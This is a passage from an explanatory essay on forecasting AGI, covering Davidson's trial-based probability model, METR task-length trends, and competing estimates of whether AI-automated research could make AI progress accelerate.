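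Davidson's model treats years that pass without AGI as failed trials, which lower the chance that it arrives in the remaining years. He calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

The 4.6% figure is not a suitable forecast today, because the model accounts for AGI not having arrived but deliberately ignores what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since AI was still far from AGI. Now it probably makes them much too low. Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to track the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models, that length has doubled every four to seven months. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic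 compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, a 2026 model did better 64% of the time.

### Slower growth in inputs, and AI as a researcher

Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 usually asked how fast the inputs to AI research would grow and how much AI itself would add to them. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, staff at the frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Neither staff nor compute can keep growing at such rates, because labs will eventually run short of people to hire and their compute can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. AI labour could make up for some of the slowdown.

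Davidson's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table below uses his central inputs for researcher-years and assumes 11% growth from 1956 to now.

| Next ten years | Growth in total researcher-years | Chance, if each researcher-year is a trial | Chance, if each 1% increase is a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of researchers stops growing | 2.0× | 51% | 3.5% |
| It keeps growing by 11% a year | 2.8× | 65% | 5% |
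| It keeps growing, and AI quadruples each researcher's output | 8.4× | 88% | 10% |

Even if the field stopped growing today, it would do as much work in the next ten years as in the last seventy. But forecasts still depend more on what counts as a trial than on how much effort is predicted. If each trial is a 1% increase in total effort, quadrupling every researcher's output only doubles the forecast probability.

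A fourfold increase in productivity is also a generous estimate. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

The table leaves out a possible feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

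The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining results from many tests. By one estimate, halving the compute needed for a given ability lets a lab build a model about 4.5 points better with the same chips. Progress sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double the lab's research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and spring 2026. If productivity quadrupled over that time, each point added only about 9%, so 4.5 points raise research effort by a little under half. With an increase that small, progress would slow once the inputs stopped growing.

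Tadepalli's model gives a more optimistic result. It distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI is efficient but can do only half the tasks, people still have to do the rest, which holds up the research. If it can do every task but is inefficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

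Tadepalli estimates a return for both capability and efficiency, meaning the number of times each doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which narrowly imply acceleration. But the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerated in only 49% of his simulations. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

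Small differences around 1 have large effects. Let E be the efficiency of AI methods relative to today, and r the strength of the whole loop. In a simple version of these models,

growth rate of E = today's growth rate × E^(r − 1).

If efficiency triples each year at first, and people and chips stay fixed, progress takes this long:

| Strength of the loop (r) | Years to 10 times today's efficiency | Years to 1,000 times |
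|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI doesn't help with research) | 8.2 | 909 |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues' figures) | 3.6 | 41 |
| 1 (the threshold) | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central value) | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The two forecasts differ by less than two years for the first tenfold gain, but by 36 years for a thousandfold gain. They assume that ideas get harder to find at one particular rate, and the differences shrink if the rate is slower.

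Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli put the return to research itself at similar values, 1 and 1.07 respectively, but they differ on how much extra research an improvement in AI produces. Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero, so that doubling AI labour eventually almost doubles research. His model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues use the gain that researchers have reported so far, at a time when people still do much of the work and experiments still need chips.

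Both calculations could be right, since one describes the recent past and the other the long run. Cunningham and colleagues think each point on the index adds more to research than it used to, and their figures end in spring 2026. A lab could check whether the threshold is met each time it adopts a new model. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.
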